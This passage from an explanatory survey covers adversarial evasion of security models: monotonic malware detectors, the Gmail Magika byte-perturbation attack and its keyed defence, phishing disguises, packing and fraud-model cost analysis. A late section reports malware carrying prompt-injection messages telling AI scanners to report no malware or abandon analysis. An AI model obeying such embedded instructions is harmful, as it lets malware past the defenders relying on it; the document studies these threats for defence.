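The researchers did not check whether the altered programs still ran. The attacks should preserve a program's behaviour, but faults in the file-editing software sometimes break it, and a criminal earns nothing from a broken file. The evasion rates are therefore upper limits on the success rate in the profit condition. The attack programs also took considerable effort to get working. They depended on outdated software, froze and contained bugs, and one sometimes returned the same file for several different inputs. A criminal would therefore face a substantial start-up cost even though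 the tools are free to download. GAMMA also made the files in the second collection more than ten times larger on average.

### A score that can only rise

The good-word attack, the Cylance trick and GAMMA all rely on detectors that lower a file's score when it contains features typical of harmless files. Fleshman and colleagues prevented this by keeping the model's weights from becoming negative during training, so a feature could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. In the linear example above, the 20 trusted strings would get a weight of zero instead of −0.1, and the score would stay at 1.5 however many of them the attacker added. The constant b then sets how much suspicious evidence the detector needs before it flags a file.

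This suits malware detection because attackers only want malware to pass as harmless. Nobody who writes a legitimate program wants an antivirus product to flag it, so it does not matter that anyone could raise a program's score.

The group tested the idea on MalConv by adding content to 1,000 malicious files, with full knowledge of the model. The evasion rate fell from 95.4% to 0.6%, and from 100% to zero for a simpler detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences.

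The few successes against MalConv unexpectedly came from replacing filler, the special value that MalConv uses to pad short files to a fixed length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the model had learned to treat filler as weak evidence of malware. Adding content to a short file removed some of that evidence. A guarantee about the weights fails if an addition can lower one of the numbers that the weights multiply. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites further studies in which added content evaded the protected MalConv, despite the theory.

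The defence also makes the detector less accurate. MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, mainly because it missed more malware. It missed 112 of 1,000 malicious files, up from 28, so unaltered malware got through four times as often. The spam filters lost more accuracy, with one falling from 96.5% to 82.6%. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) found a similar loss in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, using more than a million programs for training and testing. Their protected detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 13% less than an ordinary one.

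A company can limit this loss by using both kinds of model. Microsoft adopted the method of Incer and colleagues for its antivirus product, Defender, which runs the protected models alongside other specialised ones. Microsoft's reason was that attackers "routinely" stuff clean features into malware. This is a vendor's statement with no count, but it suggests that criminals use the basic trick without an optimiser.

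#### Choosing features that an attacker cannot lower

Gimenez and colleagues, at the French institute Inria and the German centre CISPA, set out when the guarantee holds. A detector is robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. It is enough that the attacker's changes never lower the value of any feature and that the model's score is monotonic, meaning it never falls when a feature's value rises.

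EMBER's features don't meet the first condition. Suppose that one byte value makes up 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes, or 30%. If the attacker adds 1,000 other bytes, that value's share falls to 15%, while its count stays at 300. In the group's tests, making a neural network monotonic while keeping EMBER's features made it easier to evade.

They also proved a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic model working on suitably transformed features. The proof ranks programs by the scores the robust detector already gives them, so it shows that suitable features exist but not how to find them.

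The group's framework, ERDALT, is designed to learn them from examples of attacks. An attacker might, for instance, replace one Windows function with an equivalent one. This lowers the count of the first function by one and raises the count of the second by one, so a monotonic model that relied on the first could miss the malware. ERDALT passes the counts through an extra layer before they reach the model, and this layer can learn to add the two counts. The replacement doesn't change their sum, so it doesn't help the attacker.

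To test this, Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files, with a minute for each attack. The table also gives the AUC, a measure of accuracy equal to the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random legitimate one. Guessing would give 50%. A random forest is a model that averages many decision trees.

| Model | Features | AUC | Files that no attack could hide |
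|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER, recombined | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without those that known attacks lower | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT was both more accurate and harder to evade than the ordinary network. The simple method in the last row, which drops every feature that an attack lowered in the training examples, did better still. The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of model. Only the monotonic network with hand-picked features has a guarantee in the table that does not depend on examples of attacks, and it has by far the lowest AUC. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if its training examples include every kind of change that attackers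 can make and each change affects the features in the same way in every program.

Even a perfect guarantee covers only a stated list of changes. Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 features to be hard to alter for an attacker without the malware's source code, such as a criminal who rents it. The malware's author can rewrite the program to remove the features that led to its detection. That takes more work than adding text from a game, but the author can do it once and rent the result to many customers.

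## Changing a few bytes to mislead Gmail's malware scanner

The attacks on Cylance and EMBER lowered a malware detector's score. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google got malware through Gmail without attacking a malware detector (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). They attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right scanner.

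### How Gmail checks an attachment

Gmail first runs a fast check on an attachment for signatures, patterns of bytes known from earlier malware. If it finds none, one or more programs work out the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a specialised scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues explain in *Magika* (2024) that specialised scanners need too much computing power to run on every file. Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

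Older tools identify a file's type with handwritten rules. A PDF, for example, normally begins with the characters "%PDF". Such rules work well for formats with a fixed structure but poorly for scripts. In one example from Fratantonio and colleagues, a standard tool labeled JavaScript as plain text because of the spaces around an equals sign.

Magika learned to recognise file types from 24 million examples. The version that Nasr and colleagues attacked reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and gives a probability to each of 113 types. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing the model's public release, reports that the model let Google scan 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents. Gmail kept its older file-type checks when it added Magika.

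### Why a wrong file type lets malware through

A scanner for Windows programs examines things that a PDF doesn't have, such as a table of imported functions. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to that scanner instead of the PDF scanner, and the Windows scanner finds little to examine. Both scanners work as intended. The altered file is an adversarial example against Magika, which mislabels it even though it is still a PDF.

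Let r be the share of malicious files that go to the wrong scanner, m₁ the share that the right scanner misses and m₂ the share that the wrong one misses. The share of malware that gets past the scanners is then

(1 − r)m₁ + r × m₂.

Google has not published these figures, so suppose that the right scanner misses 5% of malware and the wrong one misses 90%. If 1% of malicious files go to the wrong scanner, 5.9% of the malware gets through. If an attacker can send 90% of them to the wrong scanner, 81.5% gets through. Improving the right scanner so that it misses only 1% would reduce that total only to 81.1%.

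This weakness is older than Magika. Jana and Shmatikov showed in 2012 that files valid in more than one format could evade 20 of 36 malware detectors. A detector may stop at the first format it recognises and never check the file for malware of the other type. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched reports of real attacks and found 15 cases in which attackers had used such files, including one linked to the North Korean group Lazarus.

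### The attack on Magika

Nasr and colleagues had Magika's parameters, so they could compute gradients. A byte can only take whole values, which rules out the tiny adjustments that work on pictures and sound. They instead adapted a method from attacks on language models. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement bytes, tries them, keeps the one that most increases the model's error, and repeats.

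The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. In a test on 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them. Five bytes are a tiny part of most files but 0.3% of what Magika reads.

The group then kept the files working, as in the attacks on Windows programs. They changed only bytes that the software opening the file ignores, such as those in comments. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and more changes raised this to 100%. Office documents needed the most changes.

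As with other malware, the perturbation doesn't have to be small. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file. They count bytes to gauge how vulnerable a model is and to compare defences. The 1,130 files were probably not malware, since they came from a collection from which Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any file that an antivirus engine flagged. The 90% therefore measures how often Magika gets the file type wrong, not how often malware reaches an inbox.

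### One malicious PDF in Gmail

To test the real service, the group got permission from the Gmail team and sent files only to accounts they controlled. They found other obstacles besides Magika. Gmail blocked any file whose name ended in ".exe", and it seemed to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's label.

The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They altered it to mislead both Magika and the older file-type tools and removed ".pdf" from its name, and Gmail delivered it.

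The missing extension makes the attack less useful, because many computers use the extension to choose which program opens a file. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file.

A single delivery shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate. According to the paper, Gmail would have caught the file without the alterations, but it reports no test of the same PDF with its extension removed and its bytes unchanged. Without that test, nobody can tell how much changing the bytes helped, especially since popular products already missed the PDF.

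### What publishing the model cost and gained

Google released Magika in February 2024 to help other software identify files and to give researchers a reliable tool, and said that Gmail used it. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail ran the same version. They sent Gmail several files and found that its model behaved like the public one. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had the parameters of a model used in Gmail and could prepare a white-box attack without querying Gmail.

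Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the public model in this way. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had already found in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) that releasing a smaller version of a private model could make the private one up to 100 times more vulnerable.

In return, outsiders had sent Google more than 100 problem reports and proposed changes by September 2024. In one report, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*, a user called lebr0nli (2024) described building a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with a score of 1.0. A newer version of the model already identified the file correctly, and a maintainer proposed adding it to Magika's tests. The maintainer also wrote that making Magika completely resistant was "likely an impossible task". Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0*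 (2025) reports over a million downloads a month, so other organisations have benefited too.

Nasr and colleagues argue that publication also helps researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study is weak evidence for this, because several of them had built Magika, and Google could have given them a private model just as easily. The report from lebr0nli is better evidence, since an outsider could not have found that error without access to Magika.

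### A secret key for the private model

The group next looked for a way to keep the public model available while making Gmail's version harder to attack. An attacker would then have to train surrogate models and rely on attacks that fool them also working on Gmail's version.

Retraining the model from a different random starting point helped against an attacker with one surrogate, who succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes. But an attacker who trained several surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded much more often. The same approach defeated a private model that read slightly different parts of each file, although the attacker needed many more surrogates, up to 4,096 in the tests. It also weakened the defence that Hong and colleagues proposed, which trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's.

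Adversarial training also made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Training it to resist ten changed bytes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist 15 lowered its accuracy to below 90%. At Gmail's scale, a drop of even two percentage points would mean misclassifying an enormous number of files. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

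The defence that worked uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in several rounds under the control of a secret key. Before the private model reads a file, the system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through a single round. Identical blocks always produce the same output, so the model can still learn what the beginning of a PDF looks like after scrambling. An attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. More rounds would also hide the patterns from the model, and its accuracy fell sharply when the group tried them.

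The researchers then attacked this model with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key. Even with 50 changed bytes, they succeeded only 20% of the time. In the earlier example, misdirecting 20% of files instead of 90% would reduce the share of malware that gets through from 81.5% to 22%. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

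Training the surrogates also costs money. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika for 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. At $1 an hour, training 512 such models would cost about $84,000, while Google has to train only one. Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, so an attacker might stop after three and pay about $8,400.

The protection is limited because an attacker who can harmlessly change 1,000 bytes need not stop at 50, and the group found that changing many bytes at random could also mislead the defended model. Attackers do better by querying the private model than by relying on transfer. In Gmail, however, each query would be an email with a suspicious attachment, and the attacker might learn only whether it arrived.

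### What a criminal would have needed

Before Google changed the model, a criminal would have needed little computing power and no surrogate model. Magika, the basic attack method, and a tool for finding bytes that can safely change were all public. The criminal would still have needed malware that passed the signature check, someone who understood both gradients and file formats, and a way around Gmail's other file-type checks. Nasr and colleagues note that people who write malware and people who can construct adversarial examples usually have different skills.

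Finding victims who would open a file without an extension might have been the hardest part. Suppose a criminal spends $20,000 on specialists and emails 100,000 people. Gmail delivers 90% of the messages, one recipient in 1,000 opens the attachment, and each of the 90 infections earns $200. The income is $18,000, so the criminal loses $2,000.

Suppose the criminal instead sends the malware in a password-protected archive, which a scanner cannot read without the password. This costs $500 to prepare. Only 30% of the messages arrive, but the file looks more familiar, and one recipient in 200 opens it. The criminal gets 150 infections and a profit of $29,500. The attack on Magika would need nearly three times as many recipients to open the file to match that profit. These figures are invented, but criminals do use such archives. Koch and colleagues report that IcedID, one of the most widespread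 malicious programs of 2022, arrived in password-protected archives. A spy interested in one Linux user would have had more reason to attack Magika.

There were also easier ways to mislead Magika, which does not read most of a long file. In *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, the malware analyst Philippe Lagadec (2025) added harmless filler to more than 1,000 malicious scripts so that the code lay outside the parts that the model reads. Magika labelled every one as plain text. The attack required no gradients or knowledge of machine learning. A secret key would not prevent it, because the key scrambles the bytes that the model reads but does not change which bytes it reads. Lagadec tested the public tool and not Gmail, where other checks might have caught the scripts.

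Lagadec also found a malicious PDF in a public malware collection that Magika identified as a security certificate. The file had a few random bytes before its "%PDF" header, which most PDF readers tolerate. This trick dates from the 1990s and also misled the standard rule-based tool. *The Mimic Octopus* describes a related method in which attackers damage documents so that email filters cannot read them properly but Word or Adobe Reader can still repair them.

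Lagadec proposes checking a file's extension as well as its contents, because the extension usually determines which program will open the file on the victim's computer. Gmail already appeared to do this for PDFs, so Nasr and colleagues had to remove the extension. For files without an extension, a system could run several specialised scanners. This would take more computing time, but only for a small share of attachments.

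## How phishers, spammers and malware authors evade detection in practice

Companies that run detectors see far more real attacks than academic researchers do. Apruzzese and colleagues, including staff from Meta and the security company Norton, used that experience to study spam, phishing pages and two evasion contests. The attackers mostly relied on simple tricks and knowledge of their trade.

### Spam on Facebook

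A spammer on Facebook has to get past the four layers described earlier, which look for automation, illegitimate accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. If each layer independently let through 30% of a spammer's posts, 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of them would appear. Adversarial examples that fooled the content classifier 90% of the time would raise that share only to 2.4%, because the other three layers would still stop most posts.

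Acting like an ordinary user would help a spammer get past those three layers, but a single post earns too little. Apruzzese and colleagues note that most people don't buy fake Ray-Bans. If one post in 10,000 leads to a sale that earns $20, each post earns an average of 0.2 cents, and someone who types one a minute for eight hours makes 96 cents. To earn more, the spammer needs software and many accounts, which Facebook looks for first. A patient spammer who imitates ordinary users is harder to catch, but Facebook can tolerate missing a few because this approach is so rarely profitable.

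Spammers also learn little from being blocked. A post must pass all four layers, so a spammer whose post would pass three of them sees the same result as one whose post would pass none. By contrast, GAMMA, the automated attack on malware detectors, could use a score after every change.

The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, Facebook may quietly lower the number of posts the account can make. The spammer may then blame the content of a post for a problem with the account.

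### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its commercial phishing detector.

The detector uses several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare pages visually and look for forms where a victim might type a password. It combines their results into a score. If the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, the page goes to a human analyst.

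The study covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The company's system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. The other pages they checked had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

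| What the phisher had done | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

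The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring make it harder for software to read text in a picture, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Some pages contained misspellings such as "Passwrd", which a keyword search would miss but a victim would understand.

A phishing page with a blurred logo can be an adversarial example under the definition used here if the detector would have recognised the page with a sharp logo. The phisher apparently guessed what would work instead of computing it. Anyone with ordinary image software can blur a logo, and the blur may confuse several detectors at once.

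A visible change to a phishing page may put off victims. Suppose 1,000 people visit the page before a blocklist stops it, and 2% of them enter a password worth $10. The page earns $200. If a blurred logo lowers that to 1.5%, the page earns $150. An invisible perturbation that fooled the detector equally often would earn $50 more per page, so a phisher who spent $20,000 developing it would need 400 pages to recover the money. A large phishing operation might create that many, but the perturbation would have to keep fooling the detector across all of them.

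### Attacks that nobody notices

The phishing study could have missed the most successful attacks. Pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless never reached an analyst, so they were not among the 9,174 pages in the study. An attacker who can compute gradients may well aim for such a confident mistake, as Biggio and colleagues recommended in their work on PDF files. The researchers also inspected screenshots by eye, so they would probably have missed any perturbation too small for people to see.

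Even the pages that Apruzzese and colleagues did find do not show how the attackers made them, and the researchers concede that they could be certain only by asking the attackers. In a 2023 talk about their paper, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They hope that forensic methods for tracing how someone made an adversarial example will eventually help.

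If attackers had used gradients on 3% of the disguised pages that reached the analysts, and the researchers could recognise them, the chance of finding none among 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The study is therefore good evidence that recognisable gradient attacks were rare among pages the detector was uncertain about, but it gives little information about pages the detector passed.

An attack that makes money from thousands of people is hard to hide. Some victims of a phishing page will report it, and the company can then check whether its detector missed the page and why. If many pages were altered in the same unfamiliar way, analysts would have plenty of examples to compare. A spy who needs to deceive only one person could avoid discovery much more easily.

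### The labour behind 320 queries

In the 2021 phishing contest mentioned earlier, entrants could rewrite a page's code but had to keep its appearance. There were ten pages and seven detectors, and entrants scored a point for each detector that rated a page less than 10% likely to be phishing. Four teams reached the maximum of 70 points, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

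| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winning pair used the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions. They kept their total that low because they could see the other teams' results on a public leaderboard. They considered training a surrogate model on the detectors' outputs, but that would have taken too many queries to win, so they relied on their detailed knowledge of web pages. Without the leaderboard, they might have chosen the surrogate, which Apruzzese and colleagues think would have required less human effort.

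Suppose a specialist costs $500 a day and a query costs one cent. The person in third place worked for at most 12 days, so that solution cost at most $6,006. If the two winners worked full time throughout the contest, their solution cost $42,003, or seven times as much, although the paper gives the difference in working time as eightfold. If they worked only between their first and last submissions, it cost about $12,000.

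On the lower estimate, the winners spent an extra $6,000 on labour to save 288 queries, which would make sense only if a query cost more than $20. It might cost that much on Facebook, where a failed attempt can mean losing an account, but not for an attacker who owns a copy of the detector. A query count is therefore useful only together with the price of a query and the labour needed to avoid one. Of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none of the three included labour.

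#### Fifty malicious programs and a simple disguise

The organisers had held a similar contest for malware in 2020. In the first round, participants submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate programs and return a result within five seconds. In the second round, participants received 50 malicious programs and had to alter them so that they evaded the detectors but still worked.

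Quiring and colleagues won the first round with a detector that combined signatures, a machine-learning model and a layer meant to stop attackers from learning through repeated queries. It blocked 77% of the malware that contestants submitted in the second round. But Ceschin and colleagues, who won that round, got all 50 malicious programs past every detector, including this one, by embedding each in another program. They described their methods as "known, simple techniques".

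The 77% figure is an average over contestants of varying skill, so it would be a poor measure of a detector's safety if the best attackers could sell their method to the others.

### Packing

Criminals commonly disguise malware by packing it. A packer compresses or encrypts the program's contents and adds a short piece of code, called a loader, that restores the original program in memory and starts it when somebody runs the file. Until then, static detection can examine only the loader and a block of data that looks almost random. Packing hides the text strings and imported functions that might have identified the malware.

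Repacking a program with a different encryption key changes the file's bytes, so a signature for the old contents no longer matches. Legitimate companies also pack software to make it smaller or harder to copy, so flagging every packed file would cause many false alarms.

This method can fail because a security product may recognise the loader, which can act as a watermark, or may run the program and examine it after the loader has restored it. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep changing their packers. BetaNews' *Growing complexity means legacy security systems miss one in every 14 threats* describes a report by the security company OPSWAT, which found that criminals innovate more in evasion and distribution than in what their malware does, so the layers protecting a program can be more advanced than the program itself.

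An attacker who packs a file doesn't need to know whether the detector uses machine learning, because packing also hides the contents from handwritten rules. One developer can write a packer and supply it to many criminals. If each repacked version costs only $5 and one in ten gets past the target product, a criminal who tests versions before sending any to victims will spend an average of $50 to get one that works.

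If the antivirus company blocks each packed file after a day, a year's supply costs $18,250. The elaborate method in the earlier fraud example cost $60,000 to develop. An adversarial tool that cost the same to develop, and then produced a new working file every day at no further cost, would have to last more than three years to become cheaper than packing. These prices are invented, but the cost of an adversarial tool should be compared with the cost of replacing a packed file, not with the much larger cost of writing new malware.

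Adversarial tools may work less well against commercial products than against research detectors. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used an automated attack that evaded standard research detectors up to 90% of the time. They cite a 2023 experiment in which the best combination of attack programs evaded leading antivirus products only 15.9% of the time.

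Jurečková and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender responds. They attacked a detector repeatedly, each time adding the files that evaded it to its training data. The evasion rate fell to between 0% and 1.89%, depending on the kind of malware, and a successful evasion took up to about 100 times as many queries. Even an attacker who had already paid for the tool would therefore face rising costs. The tests covered only three families of malware and one attack method, so a different method might do better.

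Konstantin Berlin of Sophos made a related argument in the Twitter discussion described earlier, asking why adversarial examples should take priority when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. If defenders learned to detect packed malware reliably, packing would become less attractive, and some criminals might then find a more elaborate method worth the effort.

### Criminals who target machine learning

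Some criminals alter their material to deceive a model. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) found more than 4,000 altered pornographic images advertising illicit services among about four million images from social media. The distortions were easy to see, because advertisers only had to fool the software that looks for explicit content while keeping the pictures attractive to customers. Malware authors likewise add harmless content to their files, according to Microsoft's statement about its antivirus product.

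Since 2025, malware authors have also written messages to the language models that security companies use to read text from suspicious files and help decide whether the files are malicious. These messages are a form of prompt injection and do not affect how the malware runs.

In June 2025, Check Point Research described an early example of malware containing a message for AI systems that read its code. The message was an instruction to report that they had found no malware. The malware appeared to be a prototype. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the message failed against both models that Check Point tested.

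Later examples came from real attacks. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware, linked to North Korea, that contained 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that a Russia-aligned group attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that included a request AI models normally refuse. The group hoped an AI scanner would stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

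ESET also lists attempts, in open-source code packages, to mislead AI scanners. Developers build these packages into their own programs, so one package can reach many companies. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has seen attackers begin to probe AI-based code systems.

The most systematic evidence comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that carried messages intended for AI tools. At least four other attackers copied one early message word for word into nine scripts, even though writing their own would have taken little effort.

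These messages are adversarial examples when they work, but an attacker can write one without a surrogate model or any mathematics. In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Real attacks would succeed less often, because many targets either don't use a language model or don't rely on its verdict alone.

A message can also reveal the malware. Fetterman points out that it must be readable to work, so the defender can search for it. Suppose 10% of targets let an AI scanner decide whether a file is malicious, and the message misleads the scanner 35% of the time. The message then helps in 3.5% of attacks. If searching for such messages lets more than 3.5% of targets catch malware they would otherwise have missed, the attacker would do better to leave the message out.

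### Cheaper malware development

Language models can also help criminals write malware, which might lower the start-up cost of a more elaborate attack. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a developer who produced seven versions of one malicious program in six days. Unit 42 took that speed as a sign of help from a language model. Palo Alto's own products detected all seven versions, so producing more versions did not make the developer better at evading detection. The count excludes any versions that the company never saw.

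Sophos reviewed its casework for the year to June 2026 and found 86 cases that staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34 of them as malicious uses of AI. Analysts identified four more, including one in which an attacker had used the coding assistant Cursor to help evade detection. A finished program often carries no trace of the tools used to write it, and Sophos says the true number of AI-assisted attacks is likely to be higher than security companies can prove (*AI Security 2026*, 2026).

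How much attackers save by using AI depends on their skill. Cisco Talos studied attackers' conversations with AI systems, using records the attackers had left on computers. Novices used the systems to put together buggy malware, while experienced attackers got more out of them. Specialists who could already build an elaborate attack may therefore save the most.

In the earlier fraud example, the elaborate method cost $59,000 more to set up than the plain one and became more profitable after about 2,340 attempts. If AI cut both set-up costs by 90%, the difference would fall to $5,900 and the elaborate method would become more profitable after about 234 attempts. Cutting both costs by the same proportion can therefore favour the elaborate method. Attackers would not benefit from this if the elaborate method rarely worked, or if defenders used AI to block it sooner. The uses of AI that Cisco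 Talos describes are more general, such as writing malicious software and looking for vulnerabilities.

### What practitioners worry about

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences against adversarial attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote "Why do so?" from that survey to sum up the general response.

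Grosse presented the results that July at a research seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In separate interviews from the same year, most developers of machine-learning systems did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems, and a third felt insecure about adversarial attacks.

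Older surveys suggest that some of the indifference came from ignorance. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020 and found that most did not know how to respond to such attacks. Only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

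People who have never heard of an attack are unlikely to recognise one, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Staff at a company such as Sophos examine attempts to evade detection every day, so their opinions deserve more weight, though they too can study only the attacks that somebody has noticed.

Predictions of widespread attacks have not been very accurate either. In 2020, the consulting firm Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The searches of the incident database in August 2022 returned at most eight relevant reports.

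## Fraud detection for card payments and bank transfers

Someone who has stolen a card number or a bank password still has to get each payment past a fraud model. The input to these models is a table of facts about payments, and a thief can change some of those facts for a known price. Researchers can therefore estimate the cost and revenue of an evasion attack in dollars.

### How a model scores a payment

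A bank receives a transfer as a short record of the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the internet address it came from. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the bank combines this record with the customer's earlier payments to compute aggregated features. These include the number of transfers in the past hour, the total sent to the same recipient in the past 30 days, and the gap between this amount and the customer's average. A model turns the features into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or passes it to an investigator.

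Fraud usually makes up only 0.1% to 1% of the transactions in banking datasets, so models give most payments very low scores and companies set the threshold for flagging a payment well below 0.5. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Sony tried three standard attacks on a model that screened loan applications with a threshold of 0.192. None of the altered applications passed when the attacks stopped searching as soon as the score fell below 0.5, but all of them passed when the attacks used the model's actual threshold.

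A thief can choose a payment's amount and timing, and can easily change the device or email address. The thief can't change the card's past payments or the bank's internal risk scores, and usually doesn't know them.

Whether people can notice a change to a payment matters little in fraud detection, because investigators look at only the few payments that the system flags. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) question whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone could be called imperceptible, and why a thief would care. When a payment is flagged, though, the thief benefits from having left alone the fields that investigators usually check. Cartella and colleagues adapted one attack to avoid those fields, which cut the number of them it changed from 592 to 214 without lowering its success rate.

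### The price of each change

Kireev and colleagues replace the limit on a perturbation's size with a price. If g is what the thief gains from a successful payment and cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i, the utility of the attack is

u = g − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ),

where unchanged features cost nothing. A thief goes ahead only if u exceeds some minimum profit.

To find an attack, the paper's program tries every possible change to a single feature and picks the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. It then repeats the search from the altered payment until the model accepts it or the money runs out. The table applies the paper's prices to an invented example, a $200 purchase with a fraud score of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.30.

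| Change | Cost | Fall in score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different device | $0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Different email domain | $0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Different type of card | $20 | 0.35 | 0.0175 |

The program changes the device first, which lowers the score to 0.54, then the email domain (0.42) and finally the card (0.07). The attack costs $20.30 and leaves a profit of $179.70. Changing the card alone would have lowered the score to 0.27 for $20, so the program wasted 30 cents on the other two changes. On a $15 purchase, the same three changes would lose the attacker $5.30.

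This kind of search is called greedy because it never reconsiders a step. In tests on real transactions, half of its attacks were the cheapest possible. On average, its attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost over 100 times the minimum. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one took longer and did not raise the success rate.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 600,000 payments, using the three features in the example. They took the price of a card from darknet markets and estimated the costs for the other two features. They counted the amount of the payment as the attacker's gain. Average profit ranged from about $10 to $125 per attack, depending on the model. Attacks on TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, were the most profitable, and nearly all of them succeeded. A simple linear model resisted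 attacks much better, but its accuracy was only 62% even without them.

Most of the attacks' success came from the cheapest changes. A $10 budget was too small for a new card, so the attacker could spend at most 30 cents, yet an average of 45% of attacks succeeded across the three models. Raising the budget to $30, enough for a new card, increased the average only to 57%.

The profits are averages over successful attacks, so they leave out the cost of failures. If the attacker loses a $20 card with each failure, the break-even success rate is 14% (20/145) when the profit per success is $125, and 67% (20/30) when it is $10.

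In a second test, the attacker disguised automated Twitter accounts by buying likes, retweets and other activity. The dataset covered about 3,400 accounts, and the researchers valued each account at one dollar per follower. With a budget of $1,000, 80% of attacks succeeded. When no attack could cost more than the account was worth, 22% succeeded.

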